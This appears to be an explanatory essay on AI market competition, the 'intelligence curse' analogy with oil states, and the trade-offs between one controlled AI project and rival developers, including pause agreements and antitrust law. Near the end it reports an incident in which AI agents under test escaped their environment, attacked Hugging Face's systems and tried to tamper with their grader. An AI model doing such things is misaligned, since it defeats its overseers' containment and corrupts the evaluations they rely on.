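User data could have a similar effect if a popular model learned from its conversations, improved, and so attracted more users. Korinek and Vipra think such data contributes only modestly to quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from users can favour the company that is behind if extra data soon stops helping. For example, if a developer's first million conversations improve its model by ten points and its second million by one, a small rival gains far more from its next million than the leader does.

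Goldstein and Salib argue that user data has become nearly irrelevant since late 2024. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires engineers who can devise good problems and ways to check the answers. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data might matter again if models had to learn a trade such as electrical work by directing people on the job.

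Korinek and Vipra identify another way the market could tip toward monopoly, a research loop in which AI models help develop better models. Online platforms had no comparable loop. If it took hold, falling training costs would do little to help a follower catch up, because the leader's models could improve faster than costs fell.

### What has happened so far

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described one model, GPT-4, as having a large lead over all others. They had to revise that view by November 2024, because 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 and xAI had reached third place in a popular ranking 17 months after its founding.

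Different models and companies have continued to take the lead. Epoch AI counted 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A company can displace its own model with a newer one, so turnover among models does not necessarily mean turnover among companies. But Demirer and colleagues found both on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of its traffic at some point in 2025. None of the ten leading models at the end of that year had existed ten months earlier.

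Prices are harder to interpret. According to Demirer and colleagues, the best capability available in 2023 had fallen to about a thousandth of its price by late 2025. The average price customers paid per token hardly moved, because they kept switching to better models. The fall in the price of older capability doesn't by itself show that the market is competitive, since even a monopolist would pass on some of such a large fall in costs.

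Developers of closed models, who keep their weights secret, also seldom changed their prices. In any given week, a closed model had a 1.8% chance of a price change, compared with 5.5% for an open-weight model. New closed models often launched at the same price as the ones they replaced. This does not look much like the price war in the example. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their flagship prices by a fifth in November 2026, which is better evidence of competition at the frontier.

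Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models how a seller should respond when a cheap open-weight alternative appears. Customers with low-value uses take the alternative, and those with high-value uses stay. The seller does best to cut prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave. On this account, open-weight competition benefits customers who need the best model much less.

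Customers change providers less often than the model rankings change. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Demirer and colleagues found that among businesses using models through Microsoft's cloud, the share using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model, and seem to have been trying the others out. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. Demirer and colleagues found that even on OpenRouter, new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took most of their traffic from older versions.

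Even so, the balance between developers has shifted dramatically. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* gives these shares of what businesses spend on language models:

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 12% |

The paper takes its figures from other sources, so they are only a rough guide. Customers may still have been loyal, because spending was growing very quickly. Businesses added new suppliers without dropping the old ones, and most of the new spending could go to a company that had been small two years before.

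The leader changed, but the market did not become less concentrated. The three companies' squared shares add up to 2,693 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. Even without counting other companies, both totals are well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. Akimitsu's figure for the use of frontier models is much lower, at about 1,150. Part of the difference may be that cheap models count for much more in usage than in spending.

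Usage has since moved further towards cheap models, at least on OpenRouter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models had about 80% of the traffic in mid-2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American developers had 23%, even though people were using them more than before. The first figure covers every closed developer and the second only four, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly young software companies, and the service is designed to make switching easy. Switching would be much harder for a bank that has built its systems around one model.

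New companies have kept entering the market, but few of them at the top. The number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 in 2025. Nearly all the newcomers released open-weight models, and the number of closed developers stayed at ten from April to December. Cost is an obvious reason. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. That money covers far more than training, since these companies also run models for customers and three of them rent out computing power. A newcomer can rent computing power instead of building data centres, but the company it rents from may also be a competitor.

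### Vertical integration and foreclosure

Korinek and Vipra's other concern is vertical integration, in which one company works at more than one stage of production. Google, for example, designs AI chips, trains models on them and builds the models into its office software. Integration can lower prices for customers. If a model developer and a software company each add a 20% profit margin, something that costs $100 to provide sells for $144. A single company that did both jobs and added one 20% margin would charge $120.

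The danger is foreclosure, in which a supplier refuses or degrades an input that its rivals need. Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft could "strangle" OpenAI, because it was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider while also developing its own models. That has not happened, and when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it sold the model through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's.

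In the clearest case so far, a model developer moved to cut off its customer, rather than the reverse. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, lets programmers choose among several developers' models. After SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date.

OpenAI had an understandable reason to stop supplying Cursor once a competitor owned it. But the decision also put pressure on every other software company that depends on one frontier developer and might want to sell itself to another. The harm depends on how many suppliers are left. Cursor could lose OpenAI's models and still offer good ones as long as Anthropic or Google would sell to it. If only one company had a frontier model, the same decision could put a software company out of business.

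Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises a different problem because Hugging Face runs the website where thousands of developers publish open-weight models, and Nvidia makes most of the chips that run them. Hugging Face's investors in 2024 included Nvidia and two competing chipmakers, AMD and Intel. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the whole company for $12.93 billion and, according to The Next Web, promised to leave it open.

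Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep that promise, because every popular open-weight model creates demand for chips. It has much less reason to make those models run equally well on AMD's chips. Nvidia also trains its own models and could display them more prominently than others'. A promise of openness would not rule out either kind of favoritism, because neither requires closing the site to anyone.

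Competition authorities can also miss a takeover that is not structured as an acquisition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Inflection continued to exist but was no longer much of a competitor. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason for this deal and for similar ones by Amazon and Google.

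### What governments could do

Korinek and Vipra propose different remedies for different causes of concentration. Public datasets, or a duty to share data, would reduce the advantage of companies with many users. Common technical standards and services that offer several developers' models for one subscription would make it easier to switch models. To keep a leading developer from extending its lead by using its best models for research, governments could require it to disclose research results and give outsiders quick access to those models. To counter foreclosure, Korinek and Vipra suggest stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, scrutiny of exclusive contracts, and rules that require a developer to serve similar customers on similar terms. A rule requiring similar terms would be directly relevant to OpenAI's treatment of Cursor.

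Some of these remedies would be slow. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", but a company normally has to meet the criteria for three years first, while the median leader on Epoch's index stays on top for about seven weeks. Other remedies could be dangerous, because publishing research or model weights helps people who would misuse them as much as it helps competitors. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may have to give up some competition for the sake of safety.

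Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now. They particularly object to treating AI like a utility, with one approved supplier and regulated prices. The regulator would have to decide what counts as a good model and which improvements are worth paying for, but even leading researchers disagree about where progress will come from. Goldstein and Salib think the way to find out is to let many companies make large bets and accept that most will fail.

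Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave vertical integration out of their essay to concentrate on the market for models. Their case for waiting therefore doesn't cover Cursor or Hugging Face, where waiting could do harm. Korinek and Vipra note that undoing a merger often works badly because the buyer has already learned the other company's secrets.

### Competition and innovation

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because its new product replaces one that was already making money. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from its current model and a better one would earn $12 billion. The monopolist would gain only $2 billion a year by building it, while a newcomer with no existing model would gain the full $12 billion. If development costs $3 billion a year, only the newcomer would build the model.

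The effect largely disappears if the monopolist expects to lose its customers to a rival's better model. It then stands to lose $10 billion by waiting, so it has as much reason to innovate as the newcomer. Arrow's argument therefore applies mainly when dominance is durable. A developer that expects rivals to overtake it within weeks would lose customers if it delayed a new model to protect an old one.

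Too much competition can also discourage innovation, since nobody will pay for research if rivals immediately copy the results and compete the profit away. Goldstein and Salib cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for the idea of a "sweet spot" between too little competition and too much. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may be near it, with about four companies at the frontier and followers close enough to keep them innovating. The best-known evidence for a sweet spot is a study of British companies that Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues published in 2005. That study related patents to profit margins in ordinary industries, and there is no obvious way to derive an ideal number of AI developers from it, so "about four" is a guess.

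In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) draws on economic history to argue that concentration is harmful at the frontier in particular. Central control works well for catching up, when the technology already exists and the task is to adopt it efficiently, but badly when nobody knows what will succeed. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly but failed in computing, although it had good scientists and built its own version of Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, outside Moscow. Officials in Moscow directed its research, while engineers in California moved between start-ups that were trying different things.

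Japan's tightly connected companies were similarly better at refining products than at inventing them. Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, but Japan then missed the move from hardware to software. Frey partly credits American competition policy for the different outcome in the United States. The government made IBM sell its software separately from its hardware and broke up the telephone company AT&T shortly before the commercial internet took off, so no single company could decide who could try something new.

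Frey's history is more persuasive than his evidence about AI. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5% on the ARC reasoning test, which he took as a sign that scale alone would not produce breakthroughs. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version of that test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Developers had also changed their methods, most importantly by adding reinforcement learning, so the score does not quite refute him. But large companies introduced those methods and spent enormous sums using them. Frey also wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI controlled about 70% of the commercial market. That figure closely matches estimates for the end of 2023 and was out of date when he published it.

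The history applies to AI only if progress at the frontier is as unpredictable as it was in computing. Korinek and Vipra stress the scaling laws, which let a developer estimate in advance how much a model will improve with more computation. To the extent that these laws hold, building the next model is more like catching up than exploring, and one large organisation might do it well. If progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, relying on a single developer is riskier, because nobody else can pursue the ideas it rejects.

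AI that does research could change this too. A company with tens of thousands of AI researchers could try more approaches than all of Silicon Valley did in the 1980s. But a single management would still decide which results to use, and it might have an old product to protect.

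## The view that AI income frees rulers from their citizens

The worry that governments living on AI income would neglect their citizens draws heavily on research on oil-producing countries, where political scientists have studied a similar problem since about 1970.

### How a government can live without taxing work

Most governments depend on taxing what their people earn and spend, so they gain when people become more productive. Suppose a state takes 30% of earnings in tax, and a child's schooling costs it $100,000 and adds $500,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. The state gets back $150,000, which is $50,000 more than it spent. Taxpayers also have bargaining power, because they can hide income, strike or leave. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) cites historians who trace representative government in early modern England and France to the demands people made when their kings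 tried to raise taxes.

A government that gets its income from oil needs only a small workforce and some foreign buyers. Schooling its people doesn't help it sell more oil, and it can leave them untaxed. In a 1970 study of Iran, Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning of a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. In a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani, Hazem Beblawi added that the rents go directly to the state and that few people take part in generating them. At various times oil has supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several of their neighbours.

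Ross found three explanations in the case studies for how oil money weakens demands for democracy. People who pay little tax ask fewer questions about how the government spends its money. The government can buy support with jobs and subsidies. It can also keep businesses and associations dependent on it, so that no independent group grows strong enough to demand rights. In Kuwait and Qatar, merchants lost much of their influence over the government once it had oil money. In Jordan, pressure for representation grew in the 1980s as foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad declined.

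Oil money also pays for soldiers and police, and growth based on oil may never give people the education and specialised jobs that would make them harder for rulers to ignore. Not everybody accepts the argument about taxes. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, found little evidence that taxation there had ever led to demands for democracy, although harsh taxes had often led to revolts.

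### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this theory to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, corporations and bureaucracies with large resources, care about ordinary people for two reasons. People offer a return on investment, usually as taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by threatening to revolt. The first reason explains why states build schools, roads and reliable courts, and why software companies used to offer their employees perks such as laundry service.

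AGI would remove the first reason. If a machine does every job better and more cheaply than a person, schooling adds nothing to anyone's earnings, and the state in the example above loses its whole $100,000. The incentive would disappear sooner, possibly while most people still had jobs, because at a 30% tax rate the state loses money once schooling adds less than about $333,000 to lifetime earnings.

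AI could weaken the second reason too. A government with AI surveillance might detect nearly every serious threat to its power, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat any armed uprising. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and most have to prepare for the oil to run out. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove both constraints, so they think the intelligence curse will be stronger than the resource curse.

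Drago and Laine's warning sign that the curse is taking hold is that other states' revenues look more like those of oil and mining states than like the average for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD member. By comparison, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil.

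Norway and Congo are next to each other on this scale, yet Norway has the second-highest score on the Human Development Index, while nearly three quarters of Congo's population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A rising share of revenue from AI companies would therefore show that a government could neglect its people, but would be poor evidence that it was doing so. Corporate taxes are also a rough stand-in for rents, since a company with 50,000 employees pays them too. The share of revenue that comes from wages would better measure how much a state still needs its workers.

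### The same result without a ruler who wants it

A related argument, known as gradual disempowerment, holds that the state will come to need its citizens' skills much less even if no single actor controls AI, no ruler wants to be free of the public, and everyone involved means well. Companies adopt AI because it costs less than staff, and ministries adopt it because it works faster than officials. As machines do more of the work, they produce more of the output and therefore more of the tax revenue. A finance ministry choosing between a new university and a power station for data centres will increasingly find that the power station brings in more revenue.

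Part of the argument is that states have historically built schools and extended political rights when they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships that invested in education to catch up economically, and within about two generations both were democracies. If states stop needing educated people, a future dictatorship in their position might not build schools.

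Drago and Laine's argument doesn't require a single controller either. They expect several rival AI powers and think the rivalry makes things worse, because a state that spends its AI revenue on its citizens could fall behind one that spends it on more AI. The intelligence curse differs from gradual disempowerment mainly in that powerful people notice the public no longer brings in money and act on it, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen through officials who respond to the incentives without noticing them.

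*Gradual disempowerment* also raises a problem with the most obvious remedy, which is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would keep people from poverty, but they would depend on a state that did not depend on them. The state would save money when people left the country, whereas a government funded by wage taxes loses revenue if it drives its workers abroad.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

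Governments with similar rents can treat their people in clearly different ways, so rents alone don't explain why some governments neglect their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compared two such countries, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat had ruled each of them since then.

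| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog think that rulers with resource income by default keep it for themselves and a few allies, but build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. They find this pattern in most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, where Sultan Qaboos built public services quickly. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept the money, and the state hardly existed outside the security services.

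So in oil states, the second of Drago and Laine's reasons seems to matter more than the first. Neither ruler needed to tax his people, but one had more reason to fear them. Similarly, rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners because they vote, even though the state will get little further work out of them.

Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt would protect anyone from the intelligence curse. A ruler who has bought off his people still has no economic reason to care about them, and can return to repression when the danger of revolt passes. With AI to do his surveillance and fighting, he might never face that danger. If Eibl and Hertog are right about Oman, this last possibility is the most serious part of the argument, and it concerns police and armies much more than taxes.

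Norway avoided the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people have clearly benefited. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the Norwegian finance ministry, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and an attentive press before it found oil. According to Drago and Laine, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

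This is encouraging for the United States and other established democracies, because their institutions would already be in place when AI income arrived. But Norway is only a partial test, since about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and educating its citizens has remained worthwhile. No well-functioning democracy has yet experienced its people's work losing nearly all its value.

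### Does oil hinder democracy?

A few contrasting countries can illustrate almost any theory, so Ross tested the claim about oil using data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and related the score to its oil exports, as a share of its economy, five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's own earlier score.

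Oil had a clear negative effect. A country where oil exports were worth about 45% of the economy, as in Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. The same dependence on other minerals lowered the score by 2.1 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many people and yield little rent, had no such effect. Rentier theory predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if the problem is dependence on exports in general.

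The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. After five years, it would lose 0.93 points if its income had been $800 per person, but only 0.16 if its income had been $8,000.

Ross also tried to find out how oil harms democracy. If it works through taxes, adding a measure of taxation to the calculation should shrink oil's apparent effect. It did, but only by 17%. Adding government spending reduced the effect by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. The effect of taxes on democracy also faded within two or three years. Ross acknowledges that these tests are crude, but they suggest that taxes explain less of oil's effect than the AI argument requires.

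Ross's measure of taxes raises a further problem for the analogy because it groups taxes on company profits with taxes on wages and sales, as revenue associated with democracy. Drago and Laine instead treat taxes on AI companies like oil money. Ross's result does not show whether they are right, because his data included no country in which a few highly automated companies paid most of the tax.

A more general objection is that Ross was largely comparing different countries. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but it had no democracy before the oil either. Fixed effects, a standard solution, remove every lasting difference between countries and leave only the changes within each one. Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used them.

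Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, studied changes within countries using historical data going back to 1800. They asked whether a country became less democratic as it came to depend more on resources, compared with how it would probably have developed otherwise. They found no sign that growing dependence on resources undermined democracies or held back countries that were moving towards democracy.

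Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reexamined the same data and models. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of their oil industries and began to collect the rents themselves. On this view, Haber and Menaldo missed the effect partly because they assumed that oil had affected politics in the same way for 200 years.

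Other studies have reached conflicting results. Ranjit Lall (2017) filled the many gaps in historical data on oil and government with statistical estimates instead of discarding the incomplete cases, and his results support Andersen and Ross, including on the timing. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and several methods for following countries over time, and found no robust long-run effect. Oil may even have helped democracy in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning which found that oil-rich countries there were more democratic than their neighbours, and that oil-rich dictatorships were more likely to become democracies.

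Oil income has probably helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s, in some regions much more than in others. There is much less evidence that it has brought down established democracies. If AI income works like oil income, it would probably do more to keep China from becoming a democracy than to end democracy in the United States.

If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little harm to democracy while companies kept the profits, and the harm began when governments took them. AI profits now go to companies. Governments might one day take most of these profits for a good reason, such as supporting people who have lost their jobs, but they would then be in the same position as the oil states after the 1970s.

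### Objections to the AI version

Some critics reply that people will always want human teachers, nurses or musicians, so human work will keep some value. Drago and Laine answer that parents may want human teachers, but the government will no longer have a reason to pay for schools, and parents without an income can't pay for them either. The government would indeed have no reason to pay if it cared only about revenue. But voters also pay for schools because they care about their children, and would presumably continue to as long as their votes counted.

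Another objection is that supporting citizens will cost the powerful very little. If AI makes an economy ten times as large, giving everyone today's standard of living would take only a tenth of its output. A few generous people among the powerful could pay for that, even if all the others were indifferent. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would reduce the harm, but reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and that nobody should rely on comfort that somebody else can take away. Both sides may be right, since many citizens of the richest Gulf states live well but have little say in how their country is run.

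It may also be harder to take public services away than never to provide them. Equatorial Guinea had few schools or hospitals before it had oil money, and its rulers didn't build many more. The government of a rich country would have to close existing schools that parents had themselves attended. Ross's finding that oil did far less damage in richer countries is consistent with this. But a government can also let a school system decay over thirty years without closing it, which provokes less resistance.

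Some critics think this view overemphasizes economics, because AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying could end democracy long before the loss of tax revenue had much effect. Drago and Laine concede that propaganda is a separate problem, which their essays mention only in passing. They reply that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. That is plausible for a slow transition, since a general strike achieves nothing against a government that needs no workers. In a fast transition, someone might seize power while most people still had jobs, so the loss of tax revenue would have contributed little.

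People disagree more fundamentally about how far incentives determine what governments do. In 2021 the United States paid parents a much larger child tax credit, which sharply reduced child poverty. Congress then let the increase lapse, even though those children were the country's future workers. So how well a state looks after its people may not depend only on whether it needs them.

Drago and Laine agree that culture and institutions resist incentives, but they expect incentives to prevail in the long run because states that ignore them lose to states that follow them. They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, which describes how weapons changed the distribution of power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers had good weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power then spread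 more widely and economic inequality fell. The example supports the argument about force better than the argument about taxes, since the charioteers lost their position when others could fight as well as they could.

### How much of this depends on concentration?

People can lose their value as workers even if control of AI is not concentrated, and a monopoly might delay that loss. Suppose an AI worker costs $10,000 a year to run. If a monopolist charges every employer $60,000, employers will replace only the people who cost more than that. If ten developers compete and the price falls towards $10,000, employers will replace nearly everyone whose work AI can do. The state's reason to educate people then disappears faster under competition, so breaking up a dominant AI company would not preserve it.

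Rent does depend on concentration. At a price of $60,000, the monopolist makes $50,000 a year on every AI worker, and a government that can tax that one company has a source of income much like oil. Under competition, most of the gain goes to the businesses that use AI and to their customers. The government can still collect taxes, but from many companies, as it does now. The owners of those companies would have some of the bargaining power that the merchants of Kuwait lost, and would probably use it to demand good courts and secure property, though they would have less reason to demand good schools.

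The concentration of AI companies in a few countries determines which governments receive the rent. Drago and Laine write mostly about states with AI companies to tax, but most countries have no frontier developer. If companies in those countries rented AI workers from a foreign monopolist at $60,000 each, their governments would lose the taxes on wages, and most of the profit would go abroad. The governments would be independent of their workers but too poor to be generous to them. If competing suppliers sold AI cheaply, local companies would keep more of the gain, and their governments could tax it.

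A ruler who relies on taxes from one company can ignore millions of workers, but he depends on the company instead. He has to avoid offending it unless he takes it over, as the oil states took over their oil industries. The view that AI frees rulers from their citizens therefore does not settle whether the government or the company would rule.

Concentration has mixed effects on a ruler's use of force. If many developers sell AI for surveillance and policing, a dictator refused by one can buy from another. If there were only one developer, it could refuse him and leave him dependent on human police, who sometimes disobey. But if that developer worked for the government, or had become the government, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist it.

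## One controlled project or several rivals: safety and abuse of power

Some people who worry about AI accidents want governments to merge the leading developers into one project, because they think competition makes developers careless. Others think the people running such a project could seize power, and that rival developers are the best protection against this.

### The case for a single project

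Two competing companies can both skip safety tests that both would prefer to run. Suppose A and B are about to release new models in a market worth $12 billion. If they release at the same time, each earns $6 billion. Thorough testing takes three months, and a company that skips it while the other does not earns $10 billion and leaves its rival $2 billion. But each untested release also risks an accident that would hurt the whole industry, at an average cost of $1 billion to each company. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are then:

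| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 9 |
| A skips the tests | A 9, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping the tests, and the same is true of B. So both skip them and earn $4 billion each, although they would earn $6 billion each if both ran the tests. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies. A single owner of both developers would test both models and earn $12 billion.

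But that owner would still count only its own losses. If an accident cost the public $100 billion and the company $1 billion, the company might skip tests that the public would want. A merger removes the pressure from rivals, but it doesn't give a developer a new reason to protect outsiders.

Fewer projects may also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. If four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single developer. The real difference would be smaller because developers use similar methods and tend to make the same mistakes, and because one large project might train as many models as four small ones.

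A single project could use more of its lead to make its models safer. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it stops for four months to work on safety, it falls two months behind the American rival. If both companies belonged to one project, the project could stop for four months and still be two months ahead of the Chinese developer.

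A single project would also be easier to guard and inspect. A government could assign its best security specialists to one set of data centres. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, Chinese inspectors would have to check one American project instead of several companies.

### How an allied project could absorb the others

Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the single project would belong to the US government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes one that the United States would share with allies and companies. Belfield expects this "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" to be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country.

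The plan relies on controlling advanced chips. Governments would first require developers to report large training runs, and later to get approval for them. A company that refused to comply could not assemble enough chips for a frontier model. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check each country's rules. Under a further agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without certified rules could not import the best chips.

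The United States and its allies would then agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase their investment if it went well. Next, they would bring in the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Companies and countries would join mainly to get chips. A company that stayed outside could keep selling its existing models but would struggle to train new ones.

Belfield has good reason to think that governments could control the chips, since their supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each export-restricted nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Developers also had plenty of room to improve their security. In 2024, none met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which is the level needed to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

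He also says that the plan would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on ever more computation, or if developers learned to train frontier models across many scattered data centres. The plan has also become harder politically. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, so folding it into a government project would now mean dealing with a very large number of shareholders. Belfield expected institutions like these to take years or decades to build, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a few years away.

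### Slowing down without a merger

In 2026, the leading developers began discussing how they might get some of the benefits of a single project while remaining rivals. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary.

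The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the program grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland &amp; Knight to the legal problems of agreeing to slow AI development.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak then for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could make good use of extra time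 now because they can learn much more from current models.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could verify what the developers were doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

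If the companies kept such an agreement, they could use their shared lead to slow down, as a single project could. In the example above, the two American companies could both stop for four months and remain in the same order, ahead of China. This is easier with few developers, because each has to trust all the others. It also helps if everyone outside the agreement is well behind. So pacing needs some concentration at the frontier, but not a monopoly.

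Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, but an American lead of about six months is too short for that. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would be gone after a year, and American progress would have been delayed by only six months. A milder slowdown would make the lead last longer but would still gain only six months in total. Chinese developers who depend on copying American models might also slow down, which would allow a longer delay. Otherwise, a delay of a year or two would require a larger lead or China's agreement.

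Neither the US nor the Chinese government was enthusiastic. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but did not trust the industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank, and evaluators invited by Anthropic have no such power. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic.

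On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to making them safe, and more than 100 other employees were following.

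So a leading AI company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during it. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI should become, which is not the same as matching the delay. Amodei no longer thought voluntary measures were enough and called for a federal law.

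### Why competition law gets in the way

American courts might treat a joint pause as an illegal cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products.

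Even if a judge did weigh the benefits, safety might not count as one of them. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and greatest if the companies make a formal agreement with one another. The commitments and penalties that would make companies keep to a pause are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

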